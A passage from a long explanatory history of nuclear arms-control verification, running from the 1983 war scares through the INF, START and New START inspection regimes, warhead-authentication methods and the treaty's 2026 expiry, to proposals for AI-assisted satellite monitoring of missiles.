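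It is doubtful that Petrov prevented a war. Forden says that Petrov refused to pass the alert to his superiors, but Forden and two colleagues think the computer may have sent it to the General Staff anyway. Pavel Podvig, one of those colleagues, told Korducki that alerts went up the chain automatically and that "nobody would've launched anything based on that information". In his account, Soviet leaders would have fired only after nuclear explosions on their own soil, and the early warning could at most have led them to issue a preliminary command that made a later launch order possible. If he is right, the Soviet practice of waiting for explosions offered more protection against a false alarm than any single officer could.

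### Able Archer

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staffs rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in Able Archer, an annual headquarters exercise. It ended a season of larger manoeuvres that had included flying 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, later said Moscow had feared the exercise was cover for a first strike.

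The computer in this case belonged to RYaN, a KGB project to detect preparations for a surprise attack from signs such as full car parks at government offices, large blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock. No warning sensor raised an alarm. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) reports that a Soviet model with 40,000 weighted factors calculated that Soviet power would fall to 45 per cent of America's by 1984. But Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, shows from East German and other Warsaw Pact archives that RYaN was still a research project. Its planners did not settle their list of 292 indicators until 1986, and several of the intelligence services involved distrusted the computing. Miles concludes that no one would have based a decision to go to war on it.

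Soviet and East German officers had better ways of checking. They knew the exercise's script in advance. They also listened to the hourly signal that tested NATO's nuclear release network, and believed they would recognise a real order. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war.

Other evidence suggests that Soviet alarm was real. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an outside panel with access to secret American files, concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". According to Jones and colleagues, the panel found that there had been more than 36 Soviet intelligence flights, a week-long halt to other flying, and helicopters carrying nuclear weapons from storage to their units. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe,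 saw some of this activity and advised against raising American readiness in response. He did not yet know that a Soviet air army's alert included preparations for immediate nuclear use. If he had known, Perroots (1989) wrote, "I am uncertain what advice I would have given."

The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, next met on 15 November and discussed domestic business. Mikhail Gorbachev, already a member, later said the exercise never came to its attention. In War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, Miles replied to the Perroots papers that American intelligence reports cannot establish what people in Moscow believed. That is a fair objection to the claim that Soviet leaders nearly ordered an attack, but the danger at lower levels remains, because aircraft with nuclear weapons ready can cause an accident or provoke a counter-alert whatever the Politburo is discussing.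 The records are also getting harder to use. In 2025 the National Security Archive reported that the State Department had removed Able Archer documents from its published official history, the first known removal of its kind.

### Notices of exercises and launches

In September 1983, before Able Archer, the 35 states of the Helsinki process decided to hold a conference in Stockholm on stronger measures than those in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. Under the Act, states gave 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops, but none had to admit an inspector. The conference opened in January 1984 and finished in September 1986.

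| Measure | Who tells whom | What they send | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Document, 1986 | Each state tells all the other participants | Details of any exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 42 days before it starts |
| Stockholm calendar | Each state tells all the other participants | A list of the next year's notifiable exercises | By 15 November |
| Vienna Document, 1990 | A state answers any participant that asks | An explanation of unusual military activity | Within 48 hours of the request |
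| Launch-notification agreement, 1988 | The United States and the Soviet Union tell each other | The planned date, launch area and impact area of a long-range ballistic missile | At least 24 hours before launch |

The Stockholm Document also required states to invite observers to exercises with 17,000 troops or more. A government that doubted a notice could demand an inspection, which the other state could not refuse unless it had already accepted three that year. The inspected state had to admit four inspectors within 36 hours of the request and let them stay for up to 48 hours. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk under this rule in August 1987. The Vienna Document of 1990 added a yearly exchange of data on units, their locations and their main weapons, with visits to check the data.

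These rules would have covered only part of what happened in 1983. The airlift of 19,000 soldiers would have required 42 days' notice, but Able Archer put too few troops in the field to reach the threshold, and a Soviet air force alert would not have reached it either. The Vienna procedure for unusual activity would have been more useful, since NATO could have asked about the Soviet aircraft while the exercise was still going on. But the procedure allowed two days for a reply, which is reasonable for explaining a troop movement and far too long for a missile warning.

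The two superpowers dealt with missiles separately, agreeing in September 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in the State Department in Washington and the defence ministry in Moscow. Each government staffed its own centre around the clock, and a dedicated satellite link carried text and documents between the two centres. The idea had been promoted by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner, who had signed the Incidents at Sea agreement when he was navy secretary. The centres handled routine notices and left the hotline free for leaders.

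On 31 May 1988 the two governments agreed to use the centres to announce every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The Accidents Measures Agreement had covered only launches that went beyond national territory towards the other country. If a launch did not take place within four days of its planned date, the sender had to give fresh notice. For a submarine launch, the notice named only a broad area of ocean, which was enough to explain the missile's plume without revealing the submarine's position. The agreement did not cover scientific rockets.

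### Why the Soviet Union let inspectors in

At the Stockholm conference in August 1986, the Soviet Union accepted compulsory inspection. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of its General Staff, came to announce it. Soviet delegations had called such proposals espionage for three decades, so it mattered that the country's senior officer made the announcement.

The main change was that Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. He wanted to reduce military spending and improve relations with the West, and he thought secrecy harmed the Soviet Union more than it protected it. The Chernobyl reactor disaster in April 1986, which Soviet officials at first tried to conceal, strengthened his case against secrecy. That summer he let private American scientists put seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site. The Politburo overruled officers who objected to foreign inspectors.

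Soviet leaders also now had something to gain by accepting inspection. The American Pershing II missiles that arrived in West Germany from late 1983 could hit targets in the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes. A treaty abolishing them would restore some of the time Soviet leaders had to decide how to respond to an apparent attack, but the US Senate would not approve one without strict verification. The CIA had thought in 1958 that a bargain of this kind might persuade the Soviets to accept inspection.

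American officials also had reservations about inspections. Early in 1987 the United States proposed inspections at almost any site on short notice. When the Soviets showed that they might agree, American intelligence agencies and weapons companies began to worry about having Soviet inspectors in their own buildings, and Washington narrowed the proposal to listed sites.

### How the INF Treaty worked

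Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. A complete ban simplified verification because any missile of a banned type found after the elimination deadline would be a violation, so inspectors did not have to count missiles against a limit.

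Verification began with a data exchange. Each side listed the missiles and launchers it had on 1 November 1987, with their locations, dimensions and photographs, and updated the list every six months. Teams then carried out baseline inspections between July and late August 1988 to check the lists. The Americans inspected about 130 sites, including bases in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and the Soviets inspected about 30 in the United States and Western Europe.

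Each side then destroyed its missiles while inspectors from the other country watched. Crews blew up missiles, burned their rocket motors, or cut and crushed the parts. During the first six months, each side could also destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them, and the Soviet Union destroyed 72 SS-20s this way. By the deadline of 1 June 1991, the Soviet Union had eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The owner could remove the nuclear warhead and guidance system first, so the treaty did not eliminate any nuclear explosives.

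Inspectors returned to confirm that each site had closed. Afterwards each side could make surprise visits to current and former sites, 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. A team gave 16 hours' notice of its arrival but named the site only after landing. The host then had nine hours to get the inspectors there and could not remove missiles or launchers from the site in the meantime.

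The last element was permanent monitoring at a factory gate. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk, which had assembled the banned SS-20, still assembled a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's from outside. Satellites could not reliably show which missile was leaving in a closed railway car. Up to 30 Americans therefore lived at Votkinsk, measured every vehicle large enough to hold an SS-20 and could look inside a limited number of missile canisters each year. Soviet inspectors had the same rights at a former Pershing motor plant in Magna, Utah. In March 1990 the Soviets moved several missiles out of Votkinsk while the two sides were still arguing about an American X-ray machine. The machine involved a trade-off between transparency and security, because an image good enough to rule out an SS-20 might also have shown too much of the SS-25.

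The treaty combined inspection with national technical means to monitor SS-25s at their bases. Up to six times a year, the United States could ask the Soviet Union to open the shelter roofs at a chosen base and bring the missiles and launchers into the open for American satellites to photograph. The Soviets had six hours to comply.

None of this could prove that the original list was complete. Some American analysts had expected the Soviet Union to declare many more SS-20s than it did. In March 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23s, a type the treaty banned. The Soviet Union had supplied them before signing the treaty and had left them out of its data. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had some too. The Soviet Union replied that it no longer owned the missiles, and the United States accused it of bad faith. The inspectors had visited the listed sites, as the treaty provided, but these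 missiles were elsewhere.

### What START I added

Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, on 31 July 1991, after nine years of negotiations. The treaty limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and heavy bombers and to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. Since both countries would keep thousands of weapons, inspectors now had to check numbers as well as look for forbidden types.

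The treaty provided for twelve kinds of on-site inspection, plus permanent monitoring at plants that assembled mobile missiles. Some resembled the INF inspections: checks of the initial data and later updates, visits to new and closed facilities, and observation of weapons being converted or destroyed. At exhibitions, each side displayed its missiles and bombers so that inspectors could learn to tell the versions apart. After a large exercise in which mobile missiles left their bases, inspectors could check that the numbers still matched. Mobile missiles also carried individual serial numbers, which made it harder to show inspectors the same missile twice.

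START I's largest advance on SALT was in counting warheads. It still assigned a number of warheads to each missile type, as SALT II had, but up to ten times a year inspectors could choose a deployed missile and have its front section opened to check that it held no more than that number. The host could cover the warheads, so inspectors could count them but learned little about their design. The treaty counted bombers more generously, treating one equipped only for bombs and short-range missiles as a single warhead however many it could carry.

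Telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight, revealed capabilities that an inspector at a base could not see. A missile's acceleration shows how much weight it can lift, and its movements late in the flight show how many warheads it can release. With limited exceptions, START I barred both sides from encrypting or jamming telemetry. After each test, the side that conducted it also had to hand over its recordings and the information needed to interpret them, without which the other side might not have known which signal measured acceleration.

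### The unverified cuts of 1991

On 27 September 1991, two months after signing START I, Bush announced large nuclear cuts without a treaty. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and the Soviet republics were breaking away, with thousands of short-range nuclear weapons spread among them. Bush said the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range ground-launched missiles, and would remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same, and Gorbachev announced similar steps on 5 October. Both leaders also took bombers and some long-range missiles off alert.

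These were the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, announced eight days apart. They included no agreed figures, inspections or notices. Outside estimates of the Soviet short-range stockpile ran from about 12,000 warheads to more than 21,000, so the United States did not know how many there were to destroy. But a negotiation like START I could have continued past that December, when the Soviet Union ceased to exist. Each side also had its own reasons to go ahead. The Soviet government wanted the weapons out of unstable republics, and the American army had little use for shells that would have exploded in a reunified Germany.

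INF-style inspection would not have worked for most of these weapons. Guns that fire nuclear shells also fire ordinary ones, and many ships and aircraft can carry both nuclear and conventional weapons, so inspectors could not have worked out the number of nuclear weapons by counting launchers. They would have had to examine the warheads, which neither country had ever let the other do. Years later, American officials still could not confirm how much of its share Russia had carried out.

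## Warhead checks and the end of New START, 1992 to 2026

After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia kept its missiles but lost some of its ability to detect other countries' missile launches. Several of its warning radars now stood in independent countries, and it could not afford to replace its warning satellites as they failed.

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. The four-stage Black Brant XII was larger than the rockets usually launched there, and it climbed to about 1,450 kilometres. To the crew of a Russian radar near Murmansk, it looked like a Trident missile from an American submarine. One missile could not disarm Russia, but a warhead exploding high above the country might have blinded its radars ahead of a larger attack. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the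 next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, his link to the General Staff, for the first time. Within minutes the radar data showed that the rocket was flying away from Russia, and it came down near Spitsbergen.

Norway had given some 30 countries, including Russia, several weeks' notice of the launch. Its letter reached the foreign ministry in Moscow, but nobody there passed it to the radar crew. Notices under the 1988 launch-notification agreement went straight to the defence ministry's risk reduction centre, but that agreement did not cover research rockets. The letter also gave a launch window of weeks because the scientists had to wait for the right sky conditions, so someone would have had to remind the radar crew every morning.

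Some analysts doubt that the alarm was as serious as Yeltsin made it sound. He was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and had reasons to want to look in command. Even on the mildest account, the crew did not know about a launch that its government had known about for weeks.

### The warning centre that never opened

In September 1998 Yeltsin and President Clinton agreed to share warning data directly. Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed the agreement for a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow on 4 June 2000. American and Russian officers would work there together, each with a feed from their own country's satellites and radars. For every launch, the feed would give the time and place, the general class of missile, the direction of flight, and the estimated time and area of impact. The two countries would begin by sharing data on their own launches and later add other countries' launches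 that either might mistake for an attack. If the centre had existed in 1995, an American officer could have told a Russian colleague almost at once that one rocket had left Norway and was heading north.

A temporary version of the centre had already worked. Over the new year of 2000, when both governments feared the date change would disrupt their computers, Russian officers spent about three weeks beside Americans at an air force base in Colorado. During that time the centre detected short-range missiles that Russian forces fired into Chechnya.

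The Moscow centre never opened. The two governments could not agree on whether Russia would tax the imported American equipment, or on who would be liable if Americans working on the project caused damage. Both disputes were solvable, and officials announced more than once that the project would be revived. But relations worsened after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and planned missile defences in Europe, and neither government wanted the centre enough to resolve the disputes.

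It is hard to know how far a Russian officer would have trusted the American feed in a crisis, since a country planning an attack could falsify its data. Routine use would have helped, because officers who had compared the two feeds through hundreds of harmless launches would have known how closely they normally agreed. If the American feed had then left out a launch that a Russian radar had seen, the omission would have been a warning.

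### Proving that a warhead is real

START I inspectors could not confirm that the covered objects they counted on a missile were nuclear warheads, and they had no right to follow a warhead into storage. In March 1997 Clinton and Yeltsin agreed that the next treaty should also cover the destruction of warheads. Their governments never concluded that treaty, but scientists kept working on the problem it raised of how to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead without learning how the warhead works.

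Plutonium and uranium give off radiation that is useful to both inspectors and spies. In July 1989 the Soviet navy let private American scientists place a gamma-ray detector on a missile launcher aboard the cruiser *Slava*, in the Black Sea. The measurement took minutes and clearly showed plutonium and uranium-235. The detector recorded a spectrum, a graph of how many gamma rays arrive at each energy, in which each isotope produces its own peaks. From the same graph, a good physicist can also learn something about the amount of material and what surrounds it.

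One solution is to test only a few agreed attributes. In August 2000 American scientists at Los Alamos showed Russian visitors a system that tested six attributes of a weapon component: whether it contained plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, whether its mass exceeded a threshold, how old it was, whether it was metal rather than oxide, and whether it was symmetrical. An information barrier hid the radiation spectrum, so the visitors saw only a pass or fail light for each attribute. The thresholds must be loose because the exact values are secret. A state could therefore pass the test with a suitable lump of plutonium and keep the real warhead elsewhere.

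A template measurement is harder to fool. The equipment records the whole radiation pattern of a reference warhead and compares other items with it, so the lump of plutonium would fail. But the equipment has to store that secret pattern, and the inspectors have to be sure that the reference warhead is genuine. They can reduce this doubt by taking the reference from a randomly chosen deployed missile, because a state that put dummies on its missiles would be giving up some of its own deployed force.

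Both sides have to trust the electronic device that checks the warhead. The owner worries that it will leak the measurement, and the inspector worries that a hidden switch will make it report a false pass. The usual remedy is for the owner to supply several identical copies, from which the inspectors choose one to use and another to take apart. At Princeton, Kütt and Glaser (2019) built such a device, called an information barrier, using the processor of the Apple II, a home computer from the 1970s. A chip that old and simple has little room for a hidden switch, but modern AI models are far more complex.

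### A check without a secret measurement

Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, proposed a method in which the equipment never records the warhead's secret design. The name comes from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

In their method, inspectors send a beam of neutrons through the warhead to detectors on the far side. Dense parts stop more neutrons than light ones, so the counts would normally form a picture of the design. Before the inspection, though, the owner secretly loads each detector with a starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same total.

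Here is a simplified case with three detectors and an agreed total of 1,000:

| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret starting count | 700 | 300 | 550 |
| Neutrons through a genuine warhead | 300 | 700 | 450 |
| **Total for a genuine warhead** | **1,000** | **1,000** | **1,000** |
| Neutrons through a fake | 300 | 850 | 450 |
| **Total for the fake** | **1,000** | **1,150** | **1,000** |

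The inspector sees only the totals. A count of 1,000 typically varies by about 32, its square root, so an excess of 150 is almost five times the normal variation and would happen by chance about once in a million measurements. An inspector who sees three totals near 1,000 learns that the item matches the reference but learns nothing about its design.

The owner could try to hide the fake by giving detector B a starting count of 150. To prevent this, the owner must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the item under test. If the rigged set goes behind the reference, detector B reads 850 and exposes the cheating. The owner therefore has a one in two chance of escaping detection in each round. With fresh detectors and a fresh random choice each time, the chance of escaping every round falls to one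 in 32 after five rounds and about one in a thousand after ten. Rigging both sets does not help, because the reference would then fail every time.

The random variation in the counts could also reveal the secret. If detector A always started at exactly 700, only the 300 neutrons from the beam would vary, by about 17, and an inspector who repeated the measurement often enough could infer the 300 from the size of that variation. The starting counts therefore have to vary too, by as much as natural counts would, so that every total varies by 32.

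The 2014 paper relied on computer simulations. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) then tested the method on patterns of steel and aluminium cubes. They counted neutrons with bubble detectors, which are tubes of gel in which a passing neutron can leave a tiny visible bubble. These detectors store the count without any electronics to hack. Matching patterns gave flat readings, and altered ones stood out. But cubes are much simpler than warheads. The method also protects the secret only when the items match, so if an honest owner puts a warhead in the beam slightly crooked, the totals are no longer flat and reveal something about the design. No nuclear arms treaty has yet used any of these methods to authenticate warheads.

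### How New START worked

New START, which Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed in April 2010, avoided the authentication problem by counting only deployed warheads. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* gives the limits for each side as 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. The last limit made sudden expansion harder, because spare missiles are of little use without launchers. A bomber counted as one warhead even if it could carry 16 or more, because neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers and inspectors would have found none to count.

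New START counted the warheads on missiles more exactly than START I had, because each side had to declare how many were on each missile. Each side could make ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors chose a missile and counted the covered objects on it. If they found five on a missile declared to carry four, that was a violation, even if the missile had room for ten. Each side could make another eight inspections a year at places that held only non-deployed equipment. Inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm that an object was not nuclear, which is much easier than proving that it is, because the owner has no warhead design to hide.

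Every missile and bomber had its own identifying number in a shared database, and the two sides notified each other when weapons moved or changed status. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the Votkinsk plant, and report its arrival. The resident American inspectors had left Votkinsk when START I expired in December 2009, so American analysts now relied on the notice to know when to point a satellite at the gate. Inspectors at a base could later compare the number on a missile with the database. By early 2023 the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notices.

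### From the pandemic pause to expiry

Both governments stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. They extended the treaty in February 2021 for the five years it allowed, but inspections did not resume. When the United States tried to restart them in August 2022, Russia refused, saying sanctions and travel restrictions prevented its inspectors from working on equal terms. Russia then postponed the November meeting of the commission that dealt with such disputes, and in January 2023 the United States declared Russia in breach of the treaty.

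Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START on 21 February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia said it would stay within the numerical limits and would still announce its missile launches under the 1988 agreement. The United States responded by withholding its own data and most of its notices. By the time the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, no inspector had visited a base for almost six years.

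In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's central limits for one more year. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that the offer did not include verification. President Trump told a reporter that the offer sounded like a good idea but never formally answered it. In January 2026 he told an interviewer, "If it expires, it expires" (The Moscow Times, 2026).

*New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) sets out the American case for letting New START expire. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, complained that the treaty left out Russia's large stock of short-range nuclear weapons, and the administration also wanted limits on China's growing force. China refused to negotiate, saying that the United States and Russia should cut first. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators on New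 START, told senators that it would harm US security to face the Chinese build-up "while simultaneously facing a rapid Russian upload campaign", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. Uploading means putting more warheads on existing missiles. Both complaints about the treaty's scope were fair, but letting it expire did not place any limit on short-range or Chinese weapons.

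Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said a week after New START expired that Russia would respect its limits as long as the United States did. On 17 February, US Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said he knew of no agreement to observe them, as RFE/RL's *New START* reports. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp (2026), *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

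### What each side lost, and what still works

American and Russian satellites can still photograph silos, submarine ports and bomber bases, but, as in the 1970s, they cannot count the warheads on a missile. The United States could add 400 warheads by arming 200 of its Minuteman missiles with three warheads each instead of one. Russian satellites might see the work crews' trucks, but trucks also come for ordinary maintenance. DiNanno said in February that the United States had undeployed nuclear capacity it could use if the president directed. Russia can also add warheads to its missiles, and each side will have to guess how many the other has added.

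The two sides have also lost the lists of warheads on individual missiles, the movement notices, the warning before a missile leaves Votkinsk and the recordings from up to five missile tests a year. Most of this information stopped in 2023, so the treaty's expiry mainly removed the limits. It also ended the promise, carried over from 1972, not to obstruct the satellites used to check those limits. Some analysts hope that satellites and AI can replace some of what inspectors used to see. Inspection also depends on people who know how to do it, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that budget cuts at the State Department and other agencies have reduced the US capacity to carry out a new agreement.

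Agreements to prevent accidents and misunderstandings have lasted better than those limiting the number of weapons. The hotline, the Accidents Measures Agreement, the Incidents at Sea agreement, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers and the 1988 agreement on launch notices did not depend on New START, and neither government has left them. Under a 1989 agreement, each side also gives 14 days' notice of one major exercise a year that involves heavy bombers. These agreements probably survived because they are easy to keep and reveal little.

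Hours after New START expired, the Pentagon said that the United States and Russia would restore a high-level military dialogue that had stopped in 2021, The Moscow Times reports. Experts from the two countries also still meet with counterparts from China, France and the United Kingdom, and held a session in Cairo in December 2025, according to the Arms Control Association.

The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement from 2002, extends launch notices beyond the two largest nuclear powers. It also covers space rockets, which can confuse radar crews. It has 145 participating states, according to the *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs. China does not participate, and it has an agreement to exchange launch notices with Russia but not with the United States.

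### Promises without a treaty

About five years before New START ended, three researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, proposed measures that would not need a treaty. *Revamping Nuclear Arms Control* (Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi, 2020) listed five, and their *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (2021) revised these and added a sixth. All would be politically binding, meaning that governments would publicly promise to carry them out but would not be legally obliged to.

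- The United States and Russia would tell each other twice a year how many sea-launched cruise missiles they had deployed, and how many non-nuclear sea-launched boost-glide missiles, which release a warhead that glides through the atmosphere.
- They would inspect two to five pairs of empty warhead stores. Inspectors would have 12 hours at a site and could ask the host to open any warhead container. Radiation detectors would show that covered objects held no nuclear material.
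- Russia would measure the top speed of American missile-defence interceptors during test flights, to judge whether they could catch its long-range missiles. The United States would promise not to put offensive missiles in its missile-defence launchers in Europe.
- The United States and China would stop making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons, and exchange confidential figures on their stocks.
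- The United States, Russia and China would announce missile tests and space launches to one another.
- The same three countries would keep their spacecraft at an agreed distance from one another's high-altitude satellites, some of which warn of nuclear attack.

The inspections of empty stores rely on the fact that it is easier to prove warheads are absent than to prove they are present. They could show, for example, that a suspected store in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, held no warheads. But both governments would have to agree on each site, so either could refuse to open the store that most worried the other.

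Russia has traditionally preferred treaties because the next US president could easily drop a political commitment, and Moscow wants lasting guarantees about missile defence. Acton and colleagues reply that Russia cannot force Washington to accept a treaty on missile defence, any more than Washington can force Russia to accept one on short-range nuclear weapons. They suggest that political agreements could start sooner and serve as "stepping stones" to legal ones. In 2021 they noted that Russia had become more willing to consider political agreements.

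New START's history weakens the legal argument for a treaty, since the treaty was legally binding when Russia stopped the inspections and no court could make Russia resume them. Countries can also easily withdraw lawfully, as the United States had done from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A treaty is still harder to abandon quietly, and it gives inspectors detailed rights. The main thing missing from the 1991 initiatives was inspection, which governments can agree on without a treaty. But Acton and colleagues meant their six measures to accompany a successor to New START. None of them would limit the missiles and warheads that New START limited, so they cannot replace it.

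The proposal for launch notices was loosely tested on 6 July 2026, when a Chinese submarine fired a missile into the Pacific. China warned several countries beforehand and closed off sea and airspace, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026). In August the United States and 40 other countries complained that recent tests had not followed normal practice and asked for at least 24 hours' notice, according to Adnkronos' *41 Nations Call for Advance Notice of Missile Launches* (2026). Russia's foreign ministry called the request unrealistic and muddled, and said it did not concern Russia, which already took part in the Hague Code and in bilateral notice arrangements (Lenta.ru's *Стала известна реакция России на предложение США сообщать о запусках ракет* (2026)).

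*Whom do 41 countries think they are scaring?* (2026), a Chinese state newspaper editorial reprinted by People's Daily Online, reported a suspicion that the longer notice was a way to probe China's nuclear secrets. Acton and colleagues had addressed that worry in 2020. Earlier notice gives the other side time to move ships and aircraft into place to watch the test, but they judged that it would add little to what each country's sensors could already collect. China gave some notice in July anyway, so the dispute is mostly about how much notice to give and to whom.

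## AI surveillance for checking treaties and finding hidden missiles

Since inspections stopped in March 2020, the American and Russian governments have tracked each other's forces with satellites and other intelligence, which has been good enough for large changes. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) notes that in January 2025 the State Department still had "high confidence" that Russia had not carried out any large-scale activity above New START's limits.

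Satellites now take more pictures than people can study. The American company Planet has more than 150 shoebox-sized satellites that together photograph the whole Earth every day at a resolution of four metres, according to Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*. Another 21 satellites take sharper pictures and pass over a given target about six times a day. Machine learning can sort these pictures quickly, which helps governments check treaties but also helps them find and destroy missiles. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) examines how AI and advanced satellites change this transparency-security trade-off, and criticizes most writing on the subject for considering only the benefits for transparency.

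### How software finds a launcher

To train an image detector, people label thousands of pictures of launchers, fuel trucks, buses and other objects, and a deep neural network adjusts its parameters until its predictions match the labels. The network then scores each object in a new satellite image by how closely it resembles a launcher. Operators choose the score above which the software flags an object. With a lower threshold, they miss fewer launchers but get more false alarms. Useful clues for identifying mobile launchers include the vehicle's length and number of axles.

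Another method compares two images of the same place, usually taken by synthetic aperture radar. The radar sends microwave pulses to the ground and records the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. It also records each echo's phase, the point in its cycle that the wave has reached when it returns. If nobody disturbs the ground between passes, the phases match. A truck driving over sand changes the phases, so its track shows up in the processed image. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, this technique revealed the tracks of military vehicles in fields near a base at Yelnya. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses a similar technique to detect undisclosed activity at nuclear sites between satellite passes.

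Silos are the easiest missile launchers to find because building them leaves so much earth to dispose of. Digging one for an American Minuteman missile produced about 1,100 cubic metres. Korda (2026) recounts in *Eyes in the Sky* that in 2021 independent researchers found 320 new silos in China, which had until then kept only a couple of hundred nuclear weapons.

Morić and Korda show radar images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base, on which an algorithm detected and classified the planes and helicopters. But a demonstration at one base does not provide an error rate, and governments rarely publish how well their own detectors find nuclear weapons.

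### Inspections without inspectors

Morić, a physicist at Princeton, and Korda, of the Federation of American Scientists, published their proposal three months before New START expired. They wanted the United States and Russia to keep the treaty's limits, resume exchanging data and replace on-site inspections with "cooperative technical means". Each state would help the other's satellites observe its nuclear forces, instead of only promising not to obstruct them.

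| Weapon | What the owner would do | What satellites could show | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silo missiles | Open a silo door that the other side chooses, at an agreed time | Whether the silo holds a missile | A cover or an inflatable dummy might imitate one |
| Submarine missiles | Open the hatches in port | Whether the tubes hold missiles | A water seal can look like a missile canister |
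| Heavy bombers | Paint a code on the wings or fuselage | Which bomber is at which base | The whereabouts of bombers away from base |
| Mobile launchers | Mark them and bring them into the open | How many are at the base | How many are out on patrol |
| Warheads on a missile | Take off the nose cover as a satellite passes | The largest number it could be carrying | Whether the objects are real warheads or dummies |
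| Stored warheads | Put concrete blocks at the doors and sand or chains across the roads | Signs of heavy traffic | Movements of a few weapons |

AI would be used mainly at the air bases. Radar satellites would image the bases in all weather, and an algorithm would count the bombers. When the sky cleared, the system would direct a sharper camera to read the painted codes. Commercial cameras resolve about 30 centimetres, which is too coarse for some of these tasks. For instance, the small fins that mark a nuclear-capable B-52 would fill a single pixel. Government cameras are sharper. In 2019 President Trump posted a secret photograph of an Iranian launch site, and outside analysts used it to work out that American spy satellites could resolve 10 centimetres or less.

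The INF Treaty used a similar method when it required the Soviet Union to open shelter roofs for American satellites, but it also had inspectors. Morić and Korda accept that satellites alone would at first be less likely to catch a violation, but argue that large-scale cheating would still be difficult. For example, loading one large Russian missile into its silo takes about 12 hours, and commercial satellites pass often enough to detect the cranes. The missiles' owner would also reveal less than in an ordinary inspection, because a camera hundreds of kilometres up cannot measure what a warhead contains.

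The proposal could fail as New START's inspections did, because a government can stop opening its silos at any time. The refusal would at least be obvious, and Morić and Korda consider refusing to cooperate a better sign of cheating than anything inspectors usually find.

UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests a looser arrangement called demonstrative verification. A state would make a commitment on its own and publish a procedure that anyone with access to commercial satellite images could use to check it. The 1991 Presidential Nuclear Initiatives were also unilateral but included no such procedure.

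### Scarce examples, disguises and forged pictures

An AI detector needs many training pictures, but no country has many nuclear missile launchers. Most available pictures show the launchers on parade, at their bases or on exercise. Fetter and Sankaran point out that a state may never practise its full wartime concealment in peacetime, in which case nobody can collect pictures of it. Programmers can generate artificial training pictures, but only of disguises they have thought of.

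In an experiment that became public in 2021, the US Air Force trained a program on data from a sensor viewing a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle, then tested it on several missiles viewed from almost directly overhead. The program was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its output put its success rate at 90 per cent, so a commander would have had little reason to doubt it.

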